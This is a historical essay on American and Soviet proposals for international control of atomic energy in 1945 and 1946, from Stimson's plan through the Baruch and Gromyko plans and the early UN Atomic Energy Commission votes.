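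Polls from late September suggested that the public would not approve. About 70 per cent of those asked, and more than 90 per cent of the congressmen, objected to sharing atomic secrets with other nations. But Stimson had not proposed to hand over the design of the bomb. When Truman asked his cabinet for written views, Stimson's deputy and successor, Robert Patterson, replied in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He supported Stimson's plan entirely and noted that it did not include telling Russia or anyone else how to produce atomic weapons. He added that the best-qualified experts expected the American monopoly to last twenty years at most, so policy had to suit a world in which it had ended.

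Dean Acheson, who was running the State Department while Byrnes was abroad, also favoured approaching Moscow. A memorandum that reached the White House that autumn, summarised in *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union first agree to exchange scientific information and give up further destructive development, then extend the arrangement to other countries over time. It also filled two gaps in Stimson's version. It called for enough inspection to give each country confidence in the other, and for the president to explain to the public and Congress why he was approaching the Soviets.

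Byrnes missed this debate because he was in London at a conference of foreign ministers. He hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets more accommodating there, but it did not. At one tense moment Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference ended with little progress. Byrnes came home with little faith in the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, but he was no more interested in negotiating about it than before.

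The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record Byrnes explaining his position to Patterson and Forrestal on 10 October. Before leaving for London, he had begged Stimson not to recommend that the president mention international consultation at all. He thought the government should first see whether it could work out "a decent peace", and he meant to plead with Truman not to push the question. Byrnes therefore cared more about which subject was negotiated first than about which countries were approached first, and he wanted the European peace settled before atomic energy was discussed with anyone. Forrestal asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

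Byrnes raised a stronger objection on 23 October. According to the State Department's minutes, Patterson again recommended Stimson's approach, describing it as gradual and as including a right of visitation, although Stimson's own text does not mention one. Byrnes agreed that all cooperation depended on free inspection but doubted that it was possible. American representatives already had difficulty moving around Romania and Bulgaria, and he expected much worse in the Soviet Union. He had made this point to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer thought that the Americans should have approached Stalin a month earlier, but eventually conceded that the situation was bad. Patterson asked only that Byrnes make sure everyone understood the facts, and left the decision to the State Department. The exchange exposed a weakness in the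 case for talking to the rival early, but an allies-first or United Nations approach would have faced the same obstacle to inspection.

### Britain and Canada first

By then Truman had announced a different order. He had told Stimson that he agreed about taking Russia into their confidence, but his message to Congress of 3 October (Truman Library, 1945) did not mention the Soviet Union. He said he would begin discussions "first with our associates in this discovery, Great Britain and Canada", and then approach other countries. He assured Congress that the discussions would not cover the manufacturing of the bomb. He also put domestic legislation ahead of all international talks, and urged Congress to pass it whatever their outcome.

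Truman also made clear that the government could not safely wait until the United Nations was working and able to deal with the problem. On 3 October, the official policy was to start with allies, and it did not mention a broad forum. Six weeks later, the government proposed handing the whole subject to the United Nations.

British pressure partly explains the order of negotiations. Within weeks of taking office, Attlee had written to Truman that the bomb demanded "a new valuation of what are called national interests", and Brown credits him with bringing about the meeting that November. At the 10 October discussion George Harrison, who had been Stimson's aide on atomic matters, reported that the British wanted to agree on a common approach. Forrestal feared that they would use the Combined Policy Committee to reopen the whole question of the bomb's future, and he was inclined to treat the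 committee as defunct.

Gustafson describes Attlee as seeking international control of the bomb while also trying to hold the Americans to their wartime promises of an exclusive exchange with Britain. These aims were difficult to combine, because the first led towards the Soviet Union and the United Nations, while the second would have confirmed the bloc that Stimson was warning about. Britain under Attlee was less of an obstacle to approaching Moscow than it had been under Churchill, but it still had its own business to settle with the Americans before other countries joined the talks.

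### Bush's stages and the November declaration

Byrnes did not ask Bush for an American policy paper until 3 November, a week before the meeting opened. Bush proposed three stages. In the first, all nations would open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, in the second they would exchange practical information, for instance on industrial uses, and set up an inspection system. In the third, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the inspectors would watch for material diverted to bombs.

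Bush suggested first asking the Soviet Union to join the United States and Britain in proposing a United Nations agency to run the programme. The three countries would talk among themselves before the wider membership did, but only about setting up the agency. They would negotiate the substance of the programme inside it. Byrnes and Truman liked the idea. According to the Department of Energy, it particularly appealed to Byrnes because it put off direct bargaining with the Soviets.

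Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945) gave a tentative answer in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. The country would keep making the explosive material. When talks had reached a suitable point, it might announce that it would stop assembling the material into bombs and store it in bars for later use in power stations. Inspectors could check the bars once a workable inspection system existed. The only drawback would be the time needed to prepare the material for weapons. Stimson's plan had included a halt to bomb work in the opening offer to Moscow. The memorandum instead suggested a milder halt as a gesture the Americans would make on their own, when they chose.

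Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King, met in Washington and issued a joint declaration on 15 November. Bush drafted most of it. The Truman Library has the text that Truman read to reporters. The three leaders offered to exchange basic science with any nation that would fully reciprocate, but they would share practical industrial methods only when effective and enforceable safeguards existed, because the same methods could produce bombs. They asked for a United Nations commission to spread basic scientific information, confine atomic energy to peaceful purposes, eliminate atomic weapons, and design safeguards "by way of inspection and other means".

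The commission would work in separate stages, completing each before beginning the next. The leaders suggested that the first might be an exchange of scientists and scientific information, and the second a full survey of raw materials. They did not say when the United States would give up its bombs, only that it would not do so at the start. The Americans had little left to lose from the first stage because they had published much of the basic science in August, but the second would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits while the American stockpile was still growing.

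Besides settling a common British and American view, the declaration put the principle of stages on the public record before anyone had discussed it with Moscow. The three leaders also had new reasons for distrust, because a Soviet defector had recently exposed a large spy network in Canada. Brown adds that the leaders intended to replace the Quebec Agreement but keep rules on consultation before use and on the division of raw materials. Bush, Groves and Byrnes opposed those terms, and Truman soon abandoned them. Britain therefore came out of the allies-first round with much less than it had wanted, which weakens any suggestion that the Americans started with that round to protect British interests.

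The choice of a broad forum had serious defenders. On 16 November John Foster Dulles, a Republican lawyer and foreign policy adviser, urged the government to put the question before the General Assembly, which he called "the town meeting of the world". He did not know what the Assembly would recommend, but he thought it mattered more that accepting its judgment would prove that the United States really regarded itself as only a trustee of atomic power. Dulles was concerned with legitimacy in the eyes of all governments, whereas Stimson had been trying to persuade one.

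### The Moscow conference

Byrnes then quickly arranged for the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers to meet in Moscow in mid-December. In the press statement he sent to London on 6 December, quoted in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant)*, he listed atomic energy first among the subjects on which the British and Americans would exchange views with the Soviets. The Soviets put it last on the agenda, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* notes. They may have wanted to show that the bomb did not impress them.

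Byrnes's advisers Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky had drafted the American proposal. It turned the November declaration into a plan for a commission that the General Assembly would establish, with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Canada as sponsors. The version that Byrnes brought to Moscow left out the paragraph on stages and had the commission report to the Assembly.

The first objections came from home, where leading senators warned Byrnes before he left that taking the tasks in sequence would release far too much information before any real safeguards existed. TIME's *International Safety in a Package* reports that the senators wanted one package that included inspection and control from the beginning. The magazine presented the four tasks as consecutive stages, with inspection last. The three leaders had not said in November that the tasks would follow this order,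 and they had expressly refused to release industrial methods before safeguards were in place. But they had put an exchange of scientists first, and a senator could reasonably wonder how much of what those scientists knew would stay secret.

The British complained too. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had seen the latest American proposals only just before the conference. In a conversation of about 17 December that the State Department later published, he asked Byrnes not to circulate them until Wednesday the 19th, so that Attlee and other ministers could comment. The American paper is dated Tuesday the 18th. Bevin also wanted the missing paragraph on stages restored. France protested at its exclusion from the Moscow conference.

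Byrnes had dropped the paragraph on stages, but his ally held him to the three leaders' public declaration of November. He restored the paragraph and explained to Molotov that it came from that declaration. Here an agreement among allies did change what the leading state offered its rival. The effect at Moscow was small, as the minutes record no Soviet argument against stages. Molotov concentrated on who would direct the commission.

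The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) records the Soviet reply. On 22 December Molotov accepted the commission and the six sponsors, but proposed that the commission work under the direction of the Security Council, report to the Council and submit its rules of procedure for the Council's approval. He argued that the United Nations Charter made the Council primarily responsible for peace and security. Byrnes had already told Bevin privately that this arrangement bothered him because the Soviet Union could use its veto in the Council.

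They argued about it again at noon the next day, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945). Byrnes agreed that the commission should report to the Council but not that the Council should direct it. He said that almost the same states would sit on both bodies, and that someone might claim the commission could do nothing without positive orders. Bevin said that many people in England wanted the commission to answer only to the Assembly, and that atomic energy had industrial uses as well as military ones. He offered a compromise under which the Council could send special instructions on matters affecting security. Byrnes accepted it at once. Molotov said he would consider it and repeated his main point at length before the meeting moved on.

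A study in an archive of nuclear documents hosted by ICAAD concludes from the two public texts that the Western powers tried and failed to give the Assembly the largest possible role. According to the minutes, however, Bevin's provisional view on about 17 December was that the commission should report to the Security Council, so the preference for the Assembly was mainly American at first.

Byrnes also discussed atomic energy with Stalin, and by the end of the conference the Soviet government had agreed to a text close to Bevin's compromise. American diplomats later recalled that at a Kremlin dinner on 24 December Molotov joked that Conant, who had come as an adviser, might have a piece of the bomb in his pocket. Stalin cut him off, said the matter was too serious for jokes and praised the American scientists. This courtesy is weak evidence of his intentions. He had put the Soviet bomb project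 on an emergency footing on 20 August, and a commission that could only make recommendations did not require him to slow it down.

The United States had followed an order much like the one Stimson recommended, speaking to Britain, then the Soviet Union, then France and China, and then the United Nations, but what it discussed at each step was different.

| Partner | Stimson's plan of September 1945 | What the United States did |
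|---|---|---|
| Britain | Discuss an American offer and seek support for it | Publish a joint declaration with Britain and Canada in November |
| Soviet Union | Offer to stop bomb work and impound existing bombs | Ask it in December to help sponsor a UN commission |
| France and China | Bring them into the three-power agreement | Ask them to sponsor the same commission |
| United Nations | Incorporate a finished agreement | Begin negotiating the terms of control |

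At Moscow the ministers agreed on where to negotiate but did not discuss what each state would give up. The Americans therefore did not try the rivals-first approach on the terms of control in 1945, although a list of who met whom would suggest that they had. The easy Soviet agreement in December is poor evidence of how Stalin would have answered Stimson's offer.

When the senators read the communiqué, they thought that Byrnes had ignored their warning. Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign policy, took the complaint to Truman, who assured him that the United States would disclose nothing important until a complete system of inspection and control was in place. The senators, with whom no foreign partner had a chance to bargain, had thus limited what American negotiators could offer early on.

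### The Atomic Energy Commission

By 7 January 1946 Britain had put forward, in the name of all six sponsors, a resolution to set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), although Moscow had not yet formally consented. The Evening Star's *Atomic Energy* (1946) reported that the British assumed it would. The General Assembly, holding its first session in London, passed the resolution unanimously on 24 January. It was the first resolution the United Nations adopted.

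The Assembly's fifty-one members debated a text that three governments had already settled in the Kremlin. The text gave the commission the same four tasks as the November declaration, word for word, and kept the rule that the work should proceed in separate stages. The commission would send its reports to the Security Council, which would publish them unless it decided that peace and security required otherwise. In matters affecting security, the Council would direct the commission and hold it accountable.

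Every state on the Security Council had a seat on the commission, and so did Canada, even when it was not on the Council. In 1946 the commission's permanent members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Canada, and its other members were Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland. The commission could recommend a system of control but could not impose one. The Council could act on the commission's proposals only if all five permanent Council members agreed, so the Soviet Union could veto any such action even though most of the other members were politically closer to the United States. The commission did not meet until 14 June, when Bernard Baruch presented the American plan.

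## The atomic control plans of 1946 and the order of their obligations

The American plan began as a study of how to protect the United States during the talks. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to examine the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government". Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war, also sat on the committee. It concluded that the United Nations commission would expect the Americans to bring a complete plan, and on 23 January it gave the drafting to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist, and the other three were senior executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

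Within eight weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues had written *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system in which nations would run their own mines and reactors, promise not to build bombs, and let inspectors check. They unanimously gave up because peaceful and military work follow the same steps for most of the way from the mine to the weapon. Inspectors would often have to judge the intentions of a plant's owners, since the plant's activity would look the same in either case.

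Inspection would also have been extremely intrusive. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They doubted that able people would take a job looking for bad faith, and they thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, leaving them unable to search intelligently for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of.

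The consultants' solution was to change what inspectors had to look for. If only an international body may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. Noticing an operation that should not exist is much easier than proving that somebody is misusing a lawful one. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the consultants were trying to get more transparency from each intrusion.

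This depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that rich deposits of both occurred only under special conditions, so the area to search was limited.

### What the Authority would own

The consultants called their international body the Atomic Development Authority (ADA). They considered an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from that. The Authority alone would therefore carry out the following work:

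- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

The Authority would own or lease the deposits, and own the refineries, the production plants and everything they produced. Nations and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and research, run small research reactors and eventually run some power stations, with a licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected secret work somewhere it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to let the Authority in. They admitted that this idea raised many questions. It might also give a government determined to hide something a good deal of warning.

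All the large American plants stood in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or build plants of their own. The consultants wanted the Authority's charter to spread its plants and stockpiles around the world to create a strategic balance. They did not expect the Authority to defend these sites, and thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. But if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs. If the Authority ran two similar plants in each of three countries, a government that seized its pair would gain only a short head start and would give the other two a clear warning. A fourth country with no plants, however, would have to rely on one of the three for protection.

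Spreading the Authority's plants among countries would have kept a balance between them, but a country could have seized the plants on its territory. The designers of international airlines between the wars had worried about the same problem. In his speech to the United Nations, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to make a bomb from nothing. After seizing one of the Authority's plants, it might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Building plants in the Soviet Union would therefore have shortened the Soviet route to a bomb. If the plan had broken down at a late stage, several countries would have been about a year from a weapon, rather than one country having a stockpile.

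### Denatured fuel

Denaturing seemed to make it possible to spread reactors without also spreading the means to make bombs. It meant mixing plutonium or uranium-235 with a substance that made it unsuitable as an explosive but left it usable as fuel. The Authority could then lease the mixture to national power stations with only light supervision.

The consultants relied on denaturing for this purpose but listed its weaknesses. A government with complex plants and considerable skill could remove the added material, and the plants could be far smaller than Oak Ridge and Hanford, the main wartime factories. Bomb designers might also learn to use the mixture as it was. A country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, so denaturing provided a delay, which helped only if somebody noticed the diversion and acted on it.

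Safe reactors also could not replace the dangerous plants, because those plants had to make their fuel. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt generated in safe reactors would require about one kilowatt generated in dangerous ones. An atomic power industry would therefore always include plants that could make bomb material, whoever owned them.

Newspapers and the public attached more importance to denaturing than this. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, announced that Groves had called together leading Manhattan Project scientists because of questions about how much safety denaturing offered. Two months later Baruch told the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated it.

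### The order that the consultants left open

The consultants fixed only the first step, which was for the Authority to get control of raw materials, because everything else depended on it. They left it to negotiation when the United States would stop making bombs and when it would hand over its plants. They thought this timing could decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

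Acheson's committee was more concerned with timing. In a covering letter it described at least four points at which the United States would disclose information:

- During the talks, it would give other governments the theory they needed to judge the plan.
- When the Authority came into being, it would hand over most of the remaining science.
- When the Authority was ready to run factories, it would hand over industrial know-how.
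- It would explain how to build a bomb only at the end, when the Authority took over research on explosives.

The committee estimated that the opening disclosure might save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five to build a bomb. The United States stood to lose less than this suggests. Barnard and colleagues compared the information with a list of secrets that senior Manhattan Project scientists had sorted in December. All of it was either already public or in categories that those scientists wanted to release eventually, even without international control.

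According to the covering letter, the United States would have to stop making atomic bombs at some stage, but the committee took no position on whether that should happen at the outset or later. A negotiator could therefore have offered Moscow an early halt without contradicting the plan.

### Baruch's changes

Truman asked Baruch to lead the American delegation on 17 March, the day Acheson's committee sent its report to Byrnes. Baruch was a seventy-five-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War. He knew little about atomic energy but had high standing in Congress. This mattered because any treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and leading senators had already complained about the Moscow agreement. According to the Department of Energy, Baruch wanted to draft his own proposal and feared that the report, which was public by the end of March,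 would constrain him. After several months of argument, he accepted most of the report.

Baruch's main change to the consultants' plan was to add punishment. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, so as not to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties for holding a bomb or bomb material, seizing or interfering with the Authority's plants, and running dangerous projects without a licence. He also said that no Security Council veto should protect a country that broke its promise not to use atomic energy for destruction, arguing that a country could have a finished bomb soon after seizing a plant.

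He also narrowed the Authority's property rights. It would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with the exact arrangement depending on the deposit. Otherwise it would interfere as little as possible with existing private and state enterprises. This could have let an American company keep title to a mine. The change mattered much less to the Soviet government, since the Authority would still own all bomb material and manage every plant that made it.

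Baruch called control of raw materials the keystone of the plan. He wanted the Authority to obtain complete information on the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks. He said nobody could plan mining and distribution fairly until everyone had that information. The consultants had also put raw materials first, so Baruch's proposal mostly changed the emphasis. But it made clear that the Soviet Union would reveal its deposits before it knew how the Authority would share out the ore.

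Baruch's most important decision about the order of obligations was when the United States would stop making bombs, though it attracted less attention than the veto. The consultants had left the timing open. Baruch proposed that the United States stop production and dispose of its existing bombs only after governments had agreed on a control system, brought it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. He promised that the charter would fix the stages, or the means of moving between them, but gave no dates.

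### Gromyko's reply

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed almost the reverse order. Under his three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), every party would renounce making, keeping and using atomic weapons. They would also destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months setting severe penalties for violations, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. A further proposal dealt with the exchange of information and control of peaceful uses. Gromyko wanted governments to consider measures to enforce the ban only after it took effect.

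National laws of this kind might deter a private company or a rogue official, but they would do little to stop a government that was building bombs itself, because it would have to prosecute its own officials for following orders. Gromyko denied relying on national punishment alone. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed meeting on 31 July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. But a government chronology in the archive hosted by ICAAD records that the Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto over any control system, so the Council could never have acted against it. Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

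### What each side would have risked

None of the three plans included a full timetable or an estimate of what would be lost if it collapsed, so the losses below are inferences from the plans' terms.

| Plan and stage | What the United States gives | What the Soviet Union gives | American loss if the plan then collapses | Soviet loss if the plan then collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acheson-Lilienthal:** UN talks | Theory needed to judge the plan | Nothing specified | Up to a year of its lead | None, and it gains the theory |
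| Authority takes control of raw materials | Most remaining science, and control of its ore | Access for surveyors, and control of its ore | Scientific secrets, but it keeps its plants and probably its bombs | Secrecy of its deposits, and time if its bomb project has run short of ore |
| Authority takes over production | Industrial know-how, Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any similar plants | Its monopoly of production, though its plants remain on its soil | Its independent project, though it can seize Authority plants on its soil |
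| Authority takes over explosives | Bomb design, Los Alamos and any remaining bombs | Any weapons laboratory | Its bombs, but not its experience | Little more |
| **Baruch:** talks and ratification | Information needed to understand the plan | Nothing until it ratifies | Little | None |
| Authority surveys raw materials | Further information, and data on its ore | Data on its ore, access for inspectors, and its veto over punishment | Some secrets, but it keeps its bombs and can make more | Secrecy of its deposits and perhaps of its bomb project |
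| Authority takes over dangerous plants | Control of its plants, in steps | Control of its plants, and so its bomb project | Some production, but it keeps its existing bombs | Time on its own bomb while the Americans still have theirs |
| Control fully effective | Bomb production, existing bombs and remaining know-how | Nothing further | Its bombs, though plants remain on its soil | Little more |
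| **Gromyko:** ban takes effect | Bomb production | A promise not to make bombs | A few months' output | None if it cheats, and time if it complies |
| Within three months | All its bombs | Nothing, as it has none | Its stockpile, but not its plants or know-how | Nothing further |
| Within six months | A law punishing violators | A law punishing violators | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Later | Information, and controls still to be agreed | Information, and controls still to be agreed | Depends on the controls | Depends on the controls |

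### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce and a former vice-president, sent Truman a long letter about relations with the Soviet Union on 23 July. One passage became the best-known attack on Baruch's order of obligations. Wallace wrote that Moscow's only two cards were American ignorance of how far Soviet research had got and of how much uranium and thorium the Soviets had. The Americans, he argued, wanted to see both cards immediately and decide afterwards whether to continue the game.

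The middle stages of Baruch's plan largely support Wallace's criticism. If the plan collapsed after the survey of Soviet ore, the Americans would still know where the ore came from and perhaps where it went, and they would still have their bombs and the factories to make more. In his letter, titled *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* in a later edition, Wallace (1946) also complained about new long-range bombers and a search for air bases over half the globe. To Soviet planners, an inspector's map of mines and plants would have looked much like a list of targets for those bombers. Wallace asked how Americans would feel if the Soviet Union had the bomb and they did not.

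The objection has limits. Surveyors would have examined American deposits too, and the consultants thought that the Authority might need to start recording the output of American production plants in its earliest days. The Soviet Union would also have received scientific information before it revealed anything. Baruch wanted the charter to govern the transitions between stages, and did not claim the right to decide at each one whether to go on. But the United States could still have disputed whether control was "effective", and without dates the Soviet Union had no way to show that the Americans were stalling. Wallace's proposed treaty with "a definite sequence of events" would have solved this problem, but not that of the early survey, unless the Americans also gave up something important sooner.

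When the letter seemed likely to leak, the Commerce Department published it in mid-September. Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September. On 2 October Baruch told reporters that Wallace's account was either "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace answered that Baruch's inflexibility had created the impasse, according to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

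The United States objected to Gromyko's order because a country should not disarm before inspection worked. Baruch said that a nation would need "more than words" before it gave up a winning weapon. Under Gromyko's ban, the United States would have destroyed its whole stockpile within three months, while nobody could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Gromyko knew this argument well, and in a telegram of 19 December (Wilson Center, 1946) he relayed the view that a ban could protect complying states only as part of a wider control treaty.

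The stockpile mattered more to the Americans because they had cut their other forces so quickly. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that the Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946 and had about 1.4 million left at the end of June. It suggests that the bomb had become a substitute for troops.

If Gromyko's plan had openly collapsed, the United States would have lost less than the argument implied. It had only about nine bombs that summer, and it would have kept the factories, staff and know-how to replace them long before the Soviet Union had any. A secret violation would have been much more dangerous, because the Americans would have had no reason to start building bombs again until it was too late. Each government's preferred order protected it from the danger it feared most. Washington feared a hidden Soviet bomb, and Moscow feared being exposed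 to a country that already had the bomb.

A compromise would have had to combine the two orders. The United States could have stopped making bombs and sealed the material when surveyors entered the Soviet Union. If the plan had then collapsed, the United States would have lost some months of production and the Soviet Union its secrets. These losses would still have been unequal, but less so than under Baruch's plan. Bush and Groves had suggested something similar the previous November, and the consultants' report left room for it. Wallace thought the United States was in a position to try because it had far greater bargaining power than any other nation, the Press Association's *Wallace Suggests Pact* reports. He wanted to seek an agreement even though the Soviets might prefer to stall until they had caught up.

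### Whether the veto mattered

Baruch's critics argued that his quarrel with Moscow over the veto was strategically irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by threatening or fighting a war. Their willingness to do so would depend on their strength and their fear, not on a vote in the Security Council. They could also leave the treaty and rearm without asking the Council. The consultants had relied on nations being able to respond in these ways. They wanted danger signals early enough for other nations to act "alone or in concert", and plants spread widely enough that if one nation seized the plants on its territory, others could seize those on theirs.

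This argument is strong for the case Baruch emphasised, a major power racing to build a bomb. It is weaker for a small country protected by a permanent member, because the veto could have blocked sanctions that might well have worked. A government that wanted to strike early would also have lacked clear legal authority, because the Charter recognises a right of self-defence after an armed attack, and seizing a uranium plant is not one.

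The veto would have been most damaging if it had covered the Authority's routine work. A permanent member could then have blocked an inspection and prevented anyone from establishing that it had cheated. Other governments would have lost the early warning they needed to respond on their own. This problem deserved more attention than how to punish great powers, and the Americans could have given way on punishment while insisting that no government could veto an inspection.

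The demand to give up the veto was dangerous for the Soviet Union, because a majority friendly to Washington could then have found it guilty and made an American attack look like law enforcement. Even so, dropping the demand would probably not have produced an agreement. In October the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without any outside interference or control. That was one private conversation, but a government that objected to all outside control would have objected to surveyors and foreign managers as well as to punishment.

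### A plan settled in Washington

In the five months between the first meeting of Acheson's committee and Baruch's speech, American officials bargained over the terms with each other and not with the Soviet Union. The consultants had called their report "a place to begin" and wrote that many answers would have to come out of international discussion. But each later step in Washington left less to negotiate.

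Acheson's committee insisted on a step-by-step transition. Byrnes then published the report, so Congress and the press would see any retreat from it. Baruch added the demand on the veto and put the end of bomb production last. By 14 June the plan was a settlement among scientists, generals, diplomats and a negotiator chosen partly for his influence in the Senate. A concession to Gromyko might have reopened that settlement. The reluctant ally in the earlier numerical example creates the same problem, except that here the parties lowering the leader's limit were all American.

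Congress narrowed the options further that summer with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which prohibited sharing industrial information with other countries until both houses declared that effective international safeguards existed. A ratified treaty would have overridden the act, as Wu points out, but until then Baruch could not offer such information as an early concession. Wu thinks the restrictions may also have made other governments doubt that the United States meant to give up its monopoly.

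The Department of Energy's historians found that American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the staged transition. Wallace's proposal for a fixed sequence therefore challenged a part of the plan that nobody in the delegation was authorised to concede.

Earlier talks with Moscow might have exposed this difficulty before the American position hardened, but only if the Soviet government had been willing to bargain. The introduction to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, describes Stalin and Molotov as following the talks closely but not necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

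## The United Nations talks of 1946 to 1949 and why they failed

Baruch had a majority almost as soon as the talks opened. On 19 June 1946, at the meeting where Gromyko presented the Soviet plan, delegates from Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China and Mexico said their governments approved of the American proposals. Walter Bedell Smith reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that Soviet newspapers carried the news two days later. Counting the United States, seven of the twelve members of the UNAEC now backed the plan. For more than three years the United States and its supporters outvoted the Soviet Union in the commission, the Security Council and the General Assembly, but they never reached an agreement.

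### From June to October 1946

In July Gromyko told the commission's main committee that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then set aside the political questions and asked a scientific and technical committee whether effective control was possible. While the committee worked, the Americans conferred with friendly governments. The U.S. State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations* lists notes of an informal meeting with the French, Canadian and Australian delegations on 24 July, and of two more with the Canadians in August.

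The main committee received the scientists' report on 2 October. According to Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan*, the scientists considered only the technical features of atomic energy and disclaimed responsibility for political feasibility. They found no scientific reason to think that effective control was technically impossible. The Soviet member called this conclusion "hypothetical and conditional" because the information behind it was incomplete. His objection had merit, since most of the information came from two American publications that nobody outside the United States could fully check. The finding also did not address the main dispute. The scientists identified the stages at which somebody could divert material to bombs, but they did not recommend specific safeguards or consider who should own the plants.

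Molotov arrived in New York that month and made conciliatory remarks, so American officials expected a mild speech. On 29 October he told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might answer with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else". Zaidi and Dafoe add that he attacked Baruch personally and that the Americans scrambled to respond.

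### What Stalin and Molotov wanted

Molotov had sent Stalin an outline of his proposals two days before the speech. Their cables, which the historian David Holloway analyses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show how the two men changed the Soviet position that autumn.

On 12 October the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, who supervised the Soviet bomb project, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Ten days later Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control. He suggested calling for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security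 Council system. Stalin approved, commenting only that atomic inspection should be separate from the temporary inspection of other arms reductions.

The new position helped Molotov in a parallel debate on general disarmament. On 14 December a committee of the whole General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution that included most of the wording he wanted. The resolution urged the Security Council to speed up its work on keeping atomic weapons out of national forces.

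Holloway does not read the Soviet move towards inspection as a sign that Soviet leaders wanted an agreement. Stalin was already building a bomb and wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so he had reason to criticise Baruch's plan while offering a coherent alternative. The timing supports this reading, because the move answered an American criticism. Inspectors within the Security Council system might also still have been subject to a Soviet veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Soviet leaders also hoped to learn about the American bomb programme from the talks.

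Still, some of the Soviet objections were probably sincere. Skobeltsyn wrote to his own government in 1946 that any international control organisation would "in reality, probably" be American, and he had little reason to pretend to that audience.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

In November the UNAEC decided to send the Security Council a report by the end of the year, which gave Baruch a deadline. On 5 December he submitted recommendations and demanded a yes-or-no vote. On 20 December the commission approved the American plan in principle, in its first vote on any atomic plan, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946). Gromyko said he needed more time to study the proposals and stopped taking part in the discussion.

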